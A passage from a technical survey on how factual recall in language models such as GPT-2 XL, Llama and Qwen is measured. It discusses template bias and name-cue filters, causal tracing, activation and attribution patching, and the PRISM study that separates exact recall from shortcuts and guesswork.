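The template's own contribution to the answer can also change when the same relation is worded differently. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote and machine-paraphrased 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations and also varied the subjects' names. Three BERT models gave the same answer to two prompts for the same subject and relation only 15–17% of the time. Llama 3 8B did so about 40% of the time in its most consistent setting, where four worked examples preceded the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which covers 31 models, finds that phrasing can substantially change whether a model answers from what it has memorised or from the information in the prompt.

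### Cues in the subject's name

The neutral-subject test can't separate recall from a guess based on the name, because replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "It" removes the basis for both. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with two French actors. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname looks Italian. Since BERT may have guessed both answers from the names, the correct one no longer seems like good evidence that it had stored anything about Marais.

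Poerner and colleagues removed such questions from LAMA with two filters. One deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other prompted BERT with each part of a person's name, as in "Jean is a common name in the following language", and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions. It removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

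BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. Most of the loss therefore came from answers that appeared in the name, though the filter for personal names only applied to a handful of relations. As a control, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for the entity, derived from Wikipedia, so that BERT no longer saw the spelling. Accuracy was then almost the same on the full test (29.1%) and the filtered one (28.2%), so it is unlikely that the original drop occurred mainly because the remaining questions were harder.

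Guessing from a name is sometimes reasonable. Elazar and colleagues point out that if the training text never stated where Enrico Fermi was born, a good model ought to guess somewhere in Italy. They consider such guessing a fault in their own experiments because their facts come from Wikipedia, which they take the models to have seen. That argument is weaker for GPT-2. OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so the data may not have included some of the facts that researchers ask the model about.

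An invented subject whose name carries the same cue would be a better comparison than "It". *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) does something similar for current models by pairing public figures with made-up control names and measuring how much more often the real name produces the answer that matches the stored fact. This difference excludes the effect of the name cue only to the extent that the made-up names carry the same cue. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the entity and changes its name, using alternatives from Wikipedia's redirects, and finds that a model may answer correctly under one name and fail under another.

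### An audit of CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues applied such filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL gets right, a set on which much of the work on locating facts depends. To detect template bias, they replaced the subject with a pronoun or general noun and flagged the prompt if GPT-2 XL's original answer was still among its top ten predictions. To detect name cues, they prompted the model for the city or country where the name was common and applied the same top-ten threshold. With a third filter, they checked for overlap between the answer and the subject's name and found none.

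They also used Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a rough indicator of whether GPT-2 XL could have memorised the fact. About 365 prompts had subjects below their threshold of 1,000 views, and 172 of those already had a flag. Putting the two checks together gives this breakdown:

| Group | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Flag for template bias only | 335 |
| Flag for a name cue only | 155 |
| Both flags | 20 |
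| No flag, little-viewed subject | about 193 |
| No flag, more widely viewed subject | about 478 |
| No flag, no view count reported | about 28 |

Saynova and colleagues regard only the 478, or 40% of the set, as likely cases of exact recall. The true number could be lower, because some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. CounterFact had only one usable prompt for each of these facts, so they could not check whether the answer stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. In a separate run on invented subjects, which GPT-2 XL can't have learned about, 1,771 confident predictions still passed all three filters. For example, the model associated the made-up "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. The true number could also be higher, because page views are an indirect measure of how often a subject appeared in a 2019 model's training text, and a person with few views may still have had a well-known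 birthplace.

### Total effect

Instead of replacing the subject with a pronoun, one can damage it. Meng and colleagues did this as the first step of causal tracing, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The total effect is the resulting loss of probability for the model's original answer $o$:

$$TE(o) = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Saynova and colleagues averaged the drop in the answer's probability over ten runs for each prompt, with noise three times as large as the normal spread of the subject embeddings. They then divided it by $P_{\text{clean}}(o)$, so a normalised effect of 1 means the answer lost all its probability and 0 means it lost none.

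For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, the total effect was negative, meaning that corrupting the subject made the correct answer more likely. Eighteen of these had the template flag and two had the name flag. One template that recurred among them was "is affiliated with the religion of", and the answer was "Islam" each time. In another 37 prompts, the correct answer lost less than 40% of its probability. One of these contained the phrase "professionally plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey".

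Anyone can complete that sentence without knowing the athlete. But these prompts include whatever GPT-2 XL wrote before it reached the correct object, so the model itself may have written "ice" while it could see the athlete's name. Any recall of a fact about the athlete may therefore have happened one token earlier, and an experiment on "hockey" would test the wrong token. The model's continuations also produced eight prompts that contain "not", such as one stating that a medical association's expertise is *not* in the field of medicine. The dataset counts these as correct because the expected word appears.

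Over all 1,209 prompts, the rank correlation between the normalised total effect and the template flag was −0.41, meaning that flagged prompts tended to lose a smaller share of their probability. This moderate correlation is expected, because the pronoun and the noise both hide the subject. It suggests that the flag measures what it should, but it is less informative about recall, because noise removes a name cue as thoroughly as it removes access to a fact.

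Total effect can also understate the subject's contribution, because probabilities flatten out near 1. In the two invented prompts with $D = 5$, if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible tokens, the probability of "Paris" would drop from 99.3% to 62.2% when $D$ falls to 0.5, a normalised effect of only 0.37. This prompt would be below the 40% mark, along with "ice hockey", even though the subject supplied nine tenths of the preference. When $D$ falls to 4.5, the normalised effect would be 0.004.

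### A flag records an opportunity

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) says a model "has a chance of exploiting shortcuts" if it can answer correctly from part of the question. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses this idea to filter two-step questions, asking each one without its subject and again without its first relation. This works well for building a clean test set, where losing some good questions does little harm, but it is less useful for deciding how a model answered a particular question. Saynova and colleagues likewise state that their filters show only the "possibility" that GPT-2 XL used a shortcut.

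The top-ten threshold can flag a prompt for template bias even when the subject accounts for most of the answer's probability. Suppose that "Paris" ranks ninth after "It is located in the city of", with a probability of 2%, and first after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", with 60%. The threshold flags the prompt because "Paris" is in the top ten even without the subject.

Even a very small fall in $D$ doesn't settle whether the model recalls the fact. Suppose that the tower's name and the template would each bring $D$ to 4.5 alone, but together bring it only to 5, because later layers add little once the answer is clear. With a baseline of zero, $S$ and $T$ are both 4.5 and $I$ is −4. The neutral-subject test gives 4.5, just as it would if the model had no information about the Eiffel Tower. A template that expresses the same relation but favours Rome when the subject is neutral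 could distinguish the two cases. If the model still ranks Paris above Rome when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the template can't be the reason.

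## Experiments that corrupt the subject and restore internal states

Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "It" can show how much an answer depends on the subject, but not where in the network that dependence arises. To locate it, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject and then restored the model's activations one place at a time, a method they called causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes.

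### Damage and repair

Causal tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the software records the running vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embedding of every subject token before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays as it was.
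3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but at one token and one layer the software overwrites the running vector with the one from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Write $P_*(o)$ for the probability of the answer $o$ in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the vector at token $i$ and layer $l$ is how far restoring it raises that probability:

$$IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

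Hase and colleagues show the method on a prompt in which the Space Needle "is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some activation raised the probability to 0.601 (an invented figure), its indirect effect would be 0.600. Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which here would show that restoring the activation recovers 65% of the probability removed by the noise.

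A high indirect effect shows that restoring one clean vector is enough to recover much of the answer's probability while the rest of the name is still noisy. It doesn't show that the vector is necessary. If two positions each carry enough information to produce "Paris", restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one of them in an otherwise clean run leaves the answer unchanged.

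The layer with the highest effect is also not necessarily the layer that retrieves the fact. In the invented network from earlier, the MLP in layer 20 adds a Paris component at "Tower", and a head in layer 30 copies it to "of". If the first eight layers join the pieces of the name, restoring the vector at "Tower" after any layer from 8 to 29 would bring back "Paris". After layer 12, for example, the vector has no Paris component yet, but restoring it gives the MLP in layer 20 the clean input it needs to add one. Restoring the vector after layer 30 would be too late, because the head has already copied from the noisy vector. So 22 layers would have a high indirect effect, though only layer 20 retrieves the fact.

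### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that, by their definition, GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss. They call this region the early site. There is also a late site, at the final token in the last layers. This is expected because the model computes its prediction from the last vector at that position, so restoring that vector must fully restore the answer.

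The appendix to Meng and colleagues' paper gives slightly different figures. Restoring the vector after layer 15 raises the answer's probability to 15.0%, a recovery of about 6.5 points. When they picked the most effective vector at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%, a recovery of 11 points. The best layer must therefore differ from prompt to prompt, and the average curve is flatter than many of the individual curves.

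To compare the effects of attention and MLPs at the early site, they restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, with a peak around layer 32.

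These results led Meng and colleagues to propose that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the first part by severing the MLPs:

1. Record the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run.
2. Restore the clean running vector at some layer, as before.
3. Force the MLPs at that token to keep giving their corrupted outputs, so that they can't respond to the repair.
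4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from ordinary tracing.

Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues found no such transition when they severed attention instead. The invented network would behave the same way, because a clean vector after layer 12 is useless if the MLP in layer 20 can't process it, while a clean vector after layer 25 already contains the Paris component.

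This is the paper's best evidence that the MLPs help produce the answer and don't just pass along information that is already there. One weakness is that the frozen outputs are the MLPs' responses to a noisy name, so they may push the vector in a wrong direction as well as fail to push it in the right one.

### Three runs with one template

The template is intact in all three runs. The effect that "is located in the city of" has by itself on the probability of "Paris" is therefore present in both terms of the indirect effect, and most of it cancels. The remainder reflects how much the answer depends on the subject, given that template. If the template alone already makes the answer likely, restoring internal states can add little, and the trace is weak everywhere.

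The method can't separate recall of a fact about the subject from a guess based on the subject's name. As with the total effect, adding noise to "Kye Ji-Su" removes the name cue along with any learned fact, and restoring a clean vector brings both back. The model may detect that a name looks Korean and recall the person's citizenship at the same token and in the same layers.

The position of the effect can hint at whether the model is recalling a fact or relying on the prompt's wording. In most of the examples that Meng and colleagues show, the last subject token is decisive. This is true even of "NTFS", where the model recalls at the acronym's last letter that Microsoft developed the file system. In "Windows Media Player", however, the decisive word is "Windows", and in "Mitsubishi Electric", whose headquarters are in Tokyo, it is "Mitsubishi". Either word could be a name cue. But GPT-2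 XL has surely also learned real facts about Windows and Mitsubishi, and the trace looks the same whether the model uses those facts or only the name. Using such facts to answer a question about a product or a subsidiary is not obviously a shortcut.

### Swapping the subject or the template

A second real prompt can serve as the corrupted run in place of added noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. The experiment then measures how far restoring a clean activation moves the model's prediction from "Rome" back towards "Paris".

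Swapping in another subject gives some control over what the experiment can detect, because anything the two subjects share is present in every run. The Colosseum differs from the Eiffel Tower in its city, its country and how its name looks. A monument in Avignon would be a closer match, because both runs would contain whatever suggests France, and a restored activation could only help by favouring Paris over another French city. For Kye Ji-Su, the ideal replacement would be someone with an equally Korean-sounding name and a different citizenship. Noise can't provide this control, since it damages everything about the name at once.

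Changing the template while keeping the subject can show where GPT-2 uses the relation to choose an answer, but not where it recalls facts about the subject, unless the relation comes first in the sentence. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" should be completed with "Paris", and "The Eiffel Tower is located in the country of" with "France". GPT-2 never moves information to earlier positions, so every activation up to and including the second "the" is identical in the two runs. Restoring the vector at "Tower" replaces it with an exact copy of itself, so the indirect effect there is zero at every layer, whatever facts about the tower the model stores, and any effects must appear at "city" or later.

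| Corrupted run | What both runs share | What a restored activation may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on "The Eiffel Tower" | Template | A learned fact, a loose association or a name cue |
| "The Colosseum" | Template | Anything that favours Paris over Rome |
| A monument in Avignon | Template, most signs of France | What favours Paris over Avignon |
| "country" in place of "city" | Subject | The relation |

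Meng and colleagues also tried adding noise to both the subject and the token after it. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token, which rules out one trivial explanation, that this token stands out only because it is the last one with noise.

Zhang and Nanda show on another task that the choice of which words to corrupt can greatly affect the results. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. Patching found at most one of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

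### How much the settings matter

Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swaps in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last subject token. They reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Noise may disrupt the model's ordinary workings because it creates inputs unlike any in training. The evidence comes from the John and Mary task. On clean prompts, the three copying heads give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. A swap keeps this pattern but exchanges the names' roles, while noise leaves the heads dividing attention almost evenly between the names, 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the copying heads fully repaired the answer after a swap but only partly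 repaired it after noise.

Another possible reason is that a swapped subject pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. After "The Colosseum", a restored activation has to overcome a tendency to answer Rome, which the other subject tokens still reinforce. After noise, the model may not lean strongly towards any answer, so a small push towards Paris has more effect. In that case, noise and swaps both validly measure different things. Zhang and Nanda are careful not to call the noise results illusory, and in arithmetic problems given to GPT-J they found the opposite pattern, with peaks up to four times as sharp after swaps.

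The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise with one standard deviation instead of three had very little total effect, which leaves almost nothing to restore. Other noise distributions gave similar maps when the noise was strong enough.

The choice between probability and logits affects which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

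| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured in logit differences, restoring the middle subject tokens has more effect than restoring the last one. The special role of the last subject token, which much later work takes as established, is therefore partly a result of measuring in probabilities.

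The Space Needle example shows how this can happen. When the probability of "Seattle" rises from 0.001 to 0.923, its log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of everything else) rise from −6.9 to 2.5. An activation that restores half of that increase in log-odds brings the probability to only 0.099, which is 11% of the total effect. One that restores three quarters brings it to 0.534, or 58%. Two tokens that each restore half would both look minor, while one that restores three quarters would seem to account for most of the effect.

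Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, no component can lower it by more than three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head in GPT-2 small for this reason, but found it with logit differences. They recommend using logit differences together with swaps.

The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of MLPs jointly with restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured probabilities, as in the original experiments, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was weak. They suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering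 between the restored layers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone. The curved relation between logits and probabilities would widen the gap, since several small steps taken together can reach the steep part of the curve. A peak "at layer 17" in a map with windows of ten is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of five MLPs and found that the peaks of individual facts were scattered over much of the network, including layers 1–3 and 16–20. With smaller windows, more of the peaks fell in the first and last layers. They attribute this mainly to windows being cut off at the edges of the network. A window of ten centred on layer 1, for example, covers only layers 1 to 5, so it restores less than one centred on layer 5. The layer where a particular fact peaks therefore depends partly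 on the window size.

Only 74 of the 652 facts had a concentrated trace, which Hase and colleagues defined as one where at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest layer. Overlapping windows account for some of the spread, since neighbouring five-layer windows share four layers. Even so, a trace of one prompt is weak evidence that its fact depends on any particular layer. If the peak moves when the subject is swapped for another instead of corrupted with noise, or when the effect is measured by logit difference instead of probability, its location reflects those choices as well as the model.

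### Attribution patching

Restoring every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL separately would take about 3 million runs for a ten-token prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. If $h$ is an activation and $q$ is the output score, restoring the clean value in the corrupted run changes the score by approximately

$$\left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial q}{\partial h}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

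Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do the reverse. They put corrupted activations into the clean run and take the gradient there. Either way, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the network.

Gradient × activation looks almost the same as attribution patching, but it estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero, a value that real prompts may never produce. Attribution patching compares the activation with its value on another prompt. In the earlier three-number example, the activation at "Tower" was (2, −1, 3) and the gradient of the difference between Paris and Rome was (0.4, −0.2, 0), which gave a score of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the Colosseum's activation is (−1, −1, 3), the two activations differ by (3, 0, 0) and the score is 1.2. The second number no longer contributes, because it is the same for both monuments. The first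 contributes more, because it is now measured from −1 instead of from zero.

The network is still nonlinear with the new reference point. On the earlier curve $f(h) = \tanh(3h)$, the step changes the output by 0.995, but the slope at 1 gave an estimate of 0.03 and the slope at 0 gives 3. The estimated effect of the same patch can therefore be about three times too large or more than thirty times too small, depending on which run the gradient is taken from.

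Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. They worked with Pythia, a family of open models, and one test case was a pair of factual prompts, one with Barcelona and Spain and the other with Beijing and China.

The more important failure for that pair was saturated attention. A head may give one token nearly all its attention, so that slightly changing the vectors that determine the attention has almost no effect, although replacing them would redirect the head completely. The gradient is then close to zero, so the component gets a low score. Their remedy is to recompute the attention with the replaced vector, which takes little compute, and use gradients only for the later steps.

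The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, so that the two effects no longer cancel in the same way, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The method with both corrections, called AtP\*, misses fewer components, but there is no guarantee of finding them all, and they recommend checking its top candidates with real patches.

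Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than the patched component. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were practically uncorrelated. They therefore compute the next term of the approximation, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. If this term is large compared with the first estimate, they treat the estimate as unreliable and add the term as a correction. They split large changes into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

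But a small second term doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The tanh curve has no curvature at $h = 0$, so the check would pass an estimate that is three times too large. Five steps would give 1.02, close to the true 0.995. Swapping one subject for another can be a large change of this kind.

For short prompts in GPT-2, there is little reason to accept these errors when studying whole layers. Kramár and colleagues note that exact patching of large components is practical on short texts. They also cite a suspicion that the gradient estimate is worse for such components, because a linear estimate misses more of the curvature when changes are larger. Attribution patching is more useful for ranking thousands of heads or millions of neurons before testing the best candidates exactly. Improving the estimate does not change what the patch measures, so even a perfect estimate of the effect of a swap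 between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum would include the effects of every cue that distinguishes the two names.

### Newer models

Meng and colleagues found similar early sites in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two later open models, though attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in these models than in GPT-2 XL. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the comparison to 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly and focused on the last subject token.

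Restoring activations gave the familiar picture for GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 1B, with large effects in the early MLPs. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and in a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, early attention stood out instead. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
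|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the Qwen models depend on their MLPs as much as the others do. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 top tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially lowered this count in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that these models store a substantial portion of their factual associations in early attention layers.

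The evidence that early attention stores facts is weak. The third test measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, not whether it gives the right answer. Early attention could be necessary for that without holding any facts, since it might just combine the pieces of a name so that the MLPs can recognise it. Choe and colleagues checked a version of this idea by repeating the restoration experiment with single-token subjects, which need no combining, and the Qwen models still showed stronger effects in early attention. So the difference between the model families seems real, but its meaning is unclear.

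The location of the effects doesn't follow a simple rule either. Early attention also contributes in GPT-2 Large, a close relative of GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, removing early attention clearly reduced the related words, unlike in LLaMA 3.1 8B. DeepSeek's further-trained versions of Qwen and LLaMA models generally resemble the originals. Choe and colleagues compared MLP sizes, the numbers and types of attention heads, and vocabularies, but none of these explained where the effects appeared.

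## Prompts chosen so that recall and other routes to the answer can be told apart

Averaging traces over all the prompts a model completes correctly can mix recall with other routes to an answer. Using a method they call PRISM, Saynova and colleagues instead built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two larger models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They designed each set to make one route likely and traced it separately.

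### Four groups of completions

PRISM's factual prompts cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, where an organisation was founded, and what a city is the capital of. Each relation has between 5 and 16 templates, taken from ParaRel. Saynova and colleagues recorded the model's top three predictions for every combination of subject and template, and called an answer confident if it was in the top three for at least five templates. They then built four groups:

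- Generic text. These prompts are the openings of Wikipedia sentences, cut off where the next word is neither a name nor a number, so there is no fact to complete.
- Guesswork. The subjects are real but had no more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views. The answer is of the right type, such as a country, but reaches the top three for only one template.
- Shortcuts. The subjects are invented, with names from an online generator that match nothing in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The answer is confident, and exactly one of the three filters (for template bias, name cues and word overlap) flags it.
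- Exact recall. The subjects are real and had more than 1,000 page views. The answer is confident and correct, and no filter flags it.

For GPT-2 XL, this gave the following sets:

| Group | Prompts | Facts | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 1,000 | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in" | "the" |
| Guesswork | 3,282 | 3,181 | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
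| Shortcuts | 8,352 | 1,868 | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" | "Ukraine" (name cue) |
| Exact recall | 1,322 | 191 | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | "Singapore" |

The invented subjects are the best part of the design, because GPT-2 XL cannot have memorised facts about them, such as where Serok Nuvrome comes from. The evidence for the exact-recall group is weaker, since page views only suggest that a subject was common in the training data. That group's 1,322 prompts also come from 191 facts, with about seven wordings of each, so they amount to far fewer than 1,322 independent observations.

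Two of the published examples of exact recall look doubtful. One contains the surname Ong, which is common in Singapore, but the name filter did not flag it. The other is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, and the name looks Japanese even to someone who has never heard of the music genre. The name filter couldn't have caught this because it only covers people's birthplaces, places of death and citizenships. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cases and that they have none for names of things other than people.

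The confidence rule is also stricter for some relations than for others. An answer must be in the top three predictions for at least five templates, which means all five for birthplace but only 5 of 16 for country of origin. Because PRISM accepts any of the top three predictions, the model ranked some of the traced answers second or third.

### Only one group has the familiar peak

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each group. They divided each indirect effect by the prompt's total effect, so that prompts count equally whether the model initially gives the answer a probability of 5% or 80%.

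Only exact recall produced a clear peak at the middle-layer MLPs of the last subject token. For generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the final token mattered most. No position stood out for shortcuts, although the last subject token mattered somewhat more than it did for generic text. The two Llama models gave similar results.

This supports part of Meng and colleagues' account. If the middle MLPs simply processed any name, they should also have stood out for Wikipedia sentences about a named person, and they didn't. But when Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses, the peak in the middle MLPs appeared again, even though two thirds of the prompts came from groups that don't show it by themselves.

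Suppose, for example, that restoring the middle MLPs recovers 30% of the lost probability for exact-recall prompts and 3% for all others, while restoring any other layer recovers 3% for every prompt. If a third of the prompts are exact recall, the average recovery is 12% in the middle layers and 3% elsewhere. The plot of averages has an obvious peak in the middle layers, though two-thirds of the prompts have none. The effect is stronger in raw probabilities, because exact-recall answers tend to start with higher probabilities and so have more to regain. An average like the one from CounterFact is therefore good evidence that some prompts depend on the middle MLPs, but it gives little indication of how many do.

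Some of the contrast between the groups may come from how Saynova and colleagues measured it. When the template supplies the answer, the total effect can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives erratic results. They limit the ratio to between −1 and 1, but averaging erratic values could still hide a modest peak.

Probability is a more serious confound. The main results use the prompts with the most probable answers in each group. When Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of low-probability prompts instead, the final token became more important. They suggest that their test for confidence may be too crude, or that the model may work differently when it gives an answer a low probability. Comparing exact-recall and shortcut prompts whose answers have the same probability would help separate the effect of the route from that of confidence.

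### Blocking the path from the subject

Saynova and colleagues also removed information instead of restoring it. Using a technique from earlier research on recall, they blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time. At the most sensitive layers, this lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Blocking attention to the other words in early layers lowered the probability by about 50% for guesswork and generic text, but only by about 15% for exact recall.

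Blocking the subject had almost no effect on average across all shortcuts, but the answer became more likely with template shortcuts and slightly less likely with name shortcuts. The template result makes sense, since "has a citizenship of" can lead the model to "Canada" whatever the subject is, and the invented name Balo Windhair may even make "Canada" less likely.

That last effect is puzzlingly small. If GPT-2 XL infers "Ukraine" from the form of "Serok Nuvrome", information from the name must reach the final "of". It might pass through the words in between, because "citizen" can attend to the name and "of" can attend to "citizen". It might also pass through layers outside the blocked window, which covers only 9 of the 48. Saynova and colleagues say the low values need more analysis.

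The traces also differ between name and template shortcuts. The final token mattered more, relative to the last subject token, for template shortcuts. So tracing is at least somewhat sensitive to where a shortcut starts.

### Recognising the group from one trace

Group averages can differ even when individual traces are too noisy to classify. To test whether individual traces could be classified, Saynova and colleagues used a small neural network with one layer of 50 neurons. Its input was the trace of a single prompt, made up of the indirect effects in every layer at the first subject token, the last subject token and the final token. They trained it on 750 prompts from each group and tested it on another 250 from each.

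It named the right group for 73% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, where random guessing would get 25%. The figures for Llama 2 were 78% for the 7B model and 74% for the 13B model. The full results for GPT-2 XL were:

| True group | Labelled exact recall | Labelled shortcut | Labelled guesswork | Labelled generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
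| Guesswork | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |
| Generic text | 2 | 11 | 10 | 227 |

The network correctly labelled 180 of the 250 exact-recall traces. It also gave the label "exact recall" to 45 traces from other groups, so one in five of its "exact recall" labels was wrong. Generic text was the easiest group to identify, but someone studying the Eiffel Tower prompt already knows that it is about a fact, so accuracy on the three factual groups alone is more relevant. That accuracy was 67%.

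The one-in-five error rate depends on the equal group sizes in the test. If only a tenth of the prompts in another collection were exact recall, and the rest were split evenly between shortcuts and guesswork, the same rates of confusion would mean that only about 48% of the traces labelled exact recall came from exact recall.

The test may also have been too easy. There were only 191 exact-recall facts for 750 training prompts, or almost four wordings per fact. Saynova and colleagues do not mention keeping all the wordings of a fact on the same side of the split. If they divided the prompts at random, the network had been trained on other wordings of nearly every exact-recall fact in the test, and it could have learned to recognize the traces of particular subjects, such as Thomas Ong, instead of recall in general. Testing it on new facts, and ideally on a new relation, would show whether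 this happened.

A single trace therefore contains information about which group a prompt belongs to. But the network learned from PRISM's labels, so where the filters missed a name cue, it learned to classify prompts with that cue as recall.

### Familiar subjects and wrong answers

The groups in PRISM differ in how well known their subjects are, as well as in the route to the answer. The exact-recall subjects are all relatively well known, the guesswork subjects are obscure, and the shortcut subjects don't exist. A peak at the last subject token could therefore mean that GPT-2 XL recognises the subject, whether or not it recalls the particular fact. To tell recognition from recall, one would need a group of famous subjects for which the model answers by a shortcut, and PRISM doesn't include one.

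Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give an example that helps separate recall from association, though with newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B. The prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is completed with "Chicago". This is wrong, so the model can't have recalled the correct fact, but Obama and Chicago often occur together. The equivalent for the Eiffel Tower would be answering "Paris" to a question about its replica in Las Vegas.

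One study collected 12,293 prompts and sorted LLaMA's wrong answers by how much they depended on the prompt's subject. It measured this by blocking attention to the subject and calculating how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shifted. Errors with a larger shift than the average for correct answers were labeled "associated". This gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers.

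The associated errors closely resembled correct answers inside the model. Corrupting the subject's vectors, blocking attention to them or corrupting the final token's vectors had similar effects on both. Cheang and colleagues point out that the sorting rule made the similarity inevitable for attention. They regard the two corruption experiments as independent confirmation, but corrupting the subject's vectors removes much the same information as blocking attention to them.

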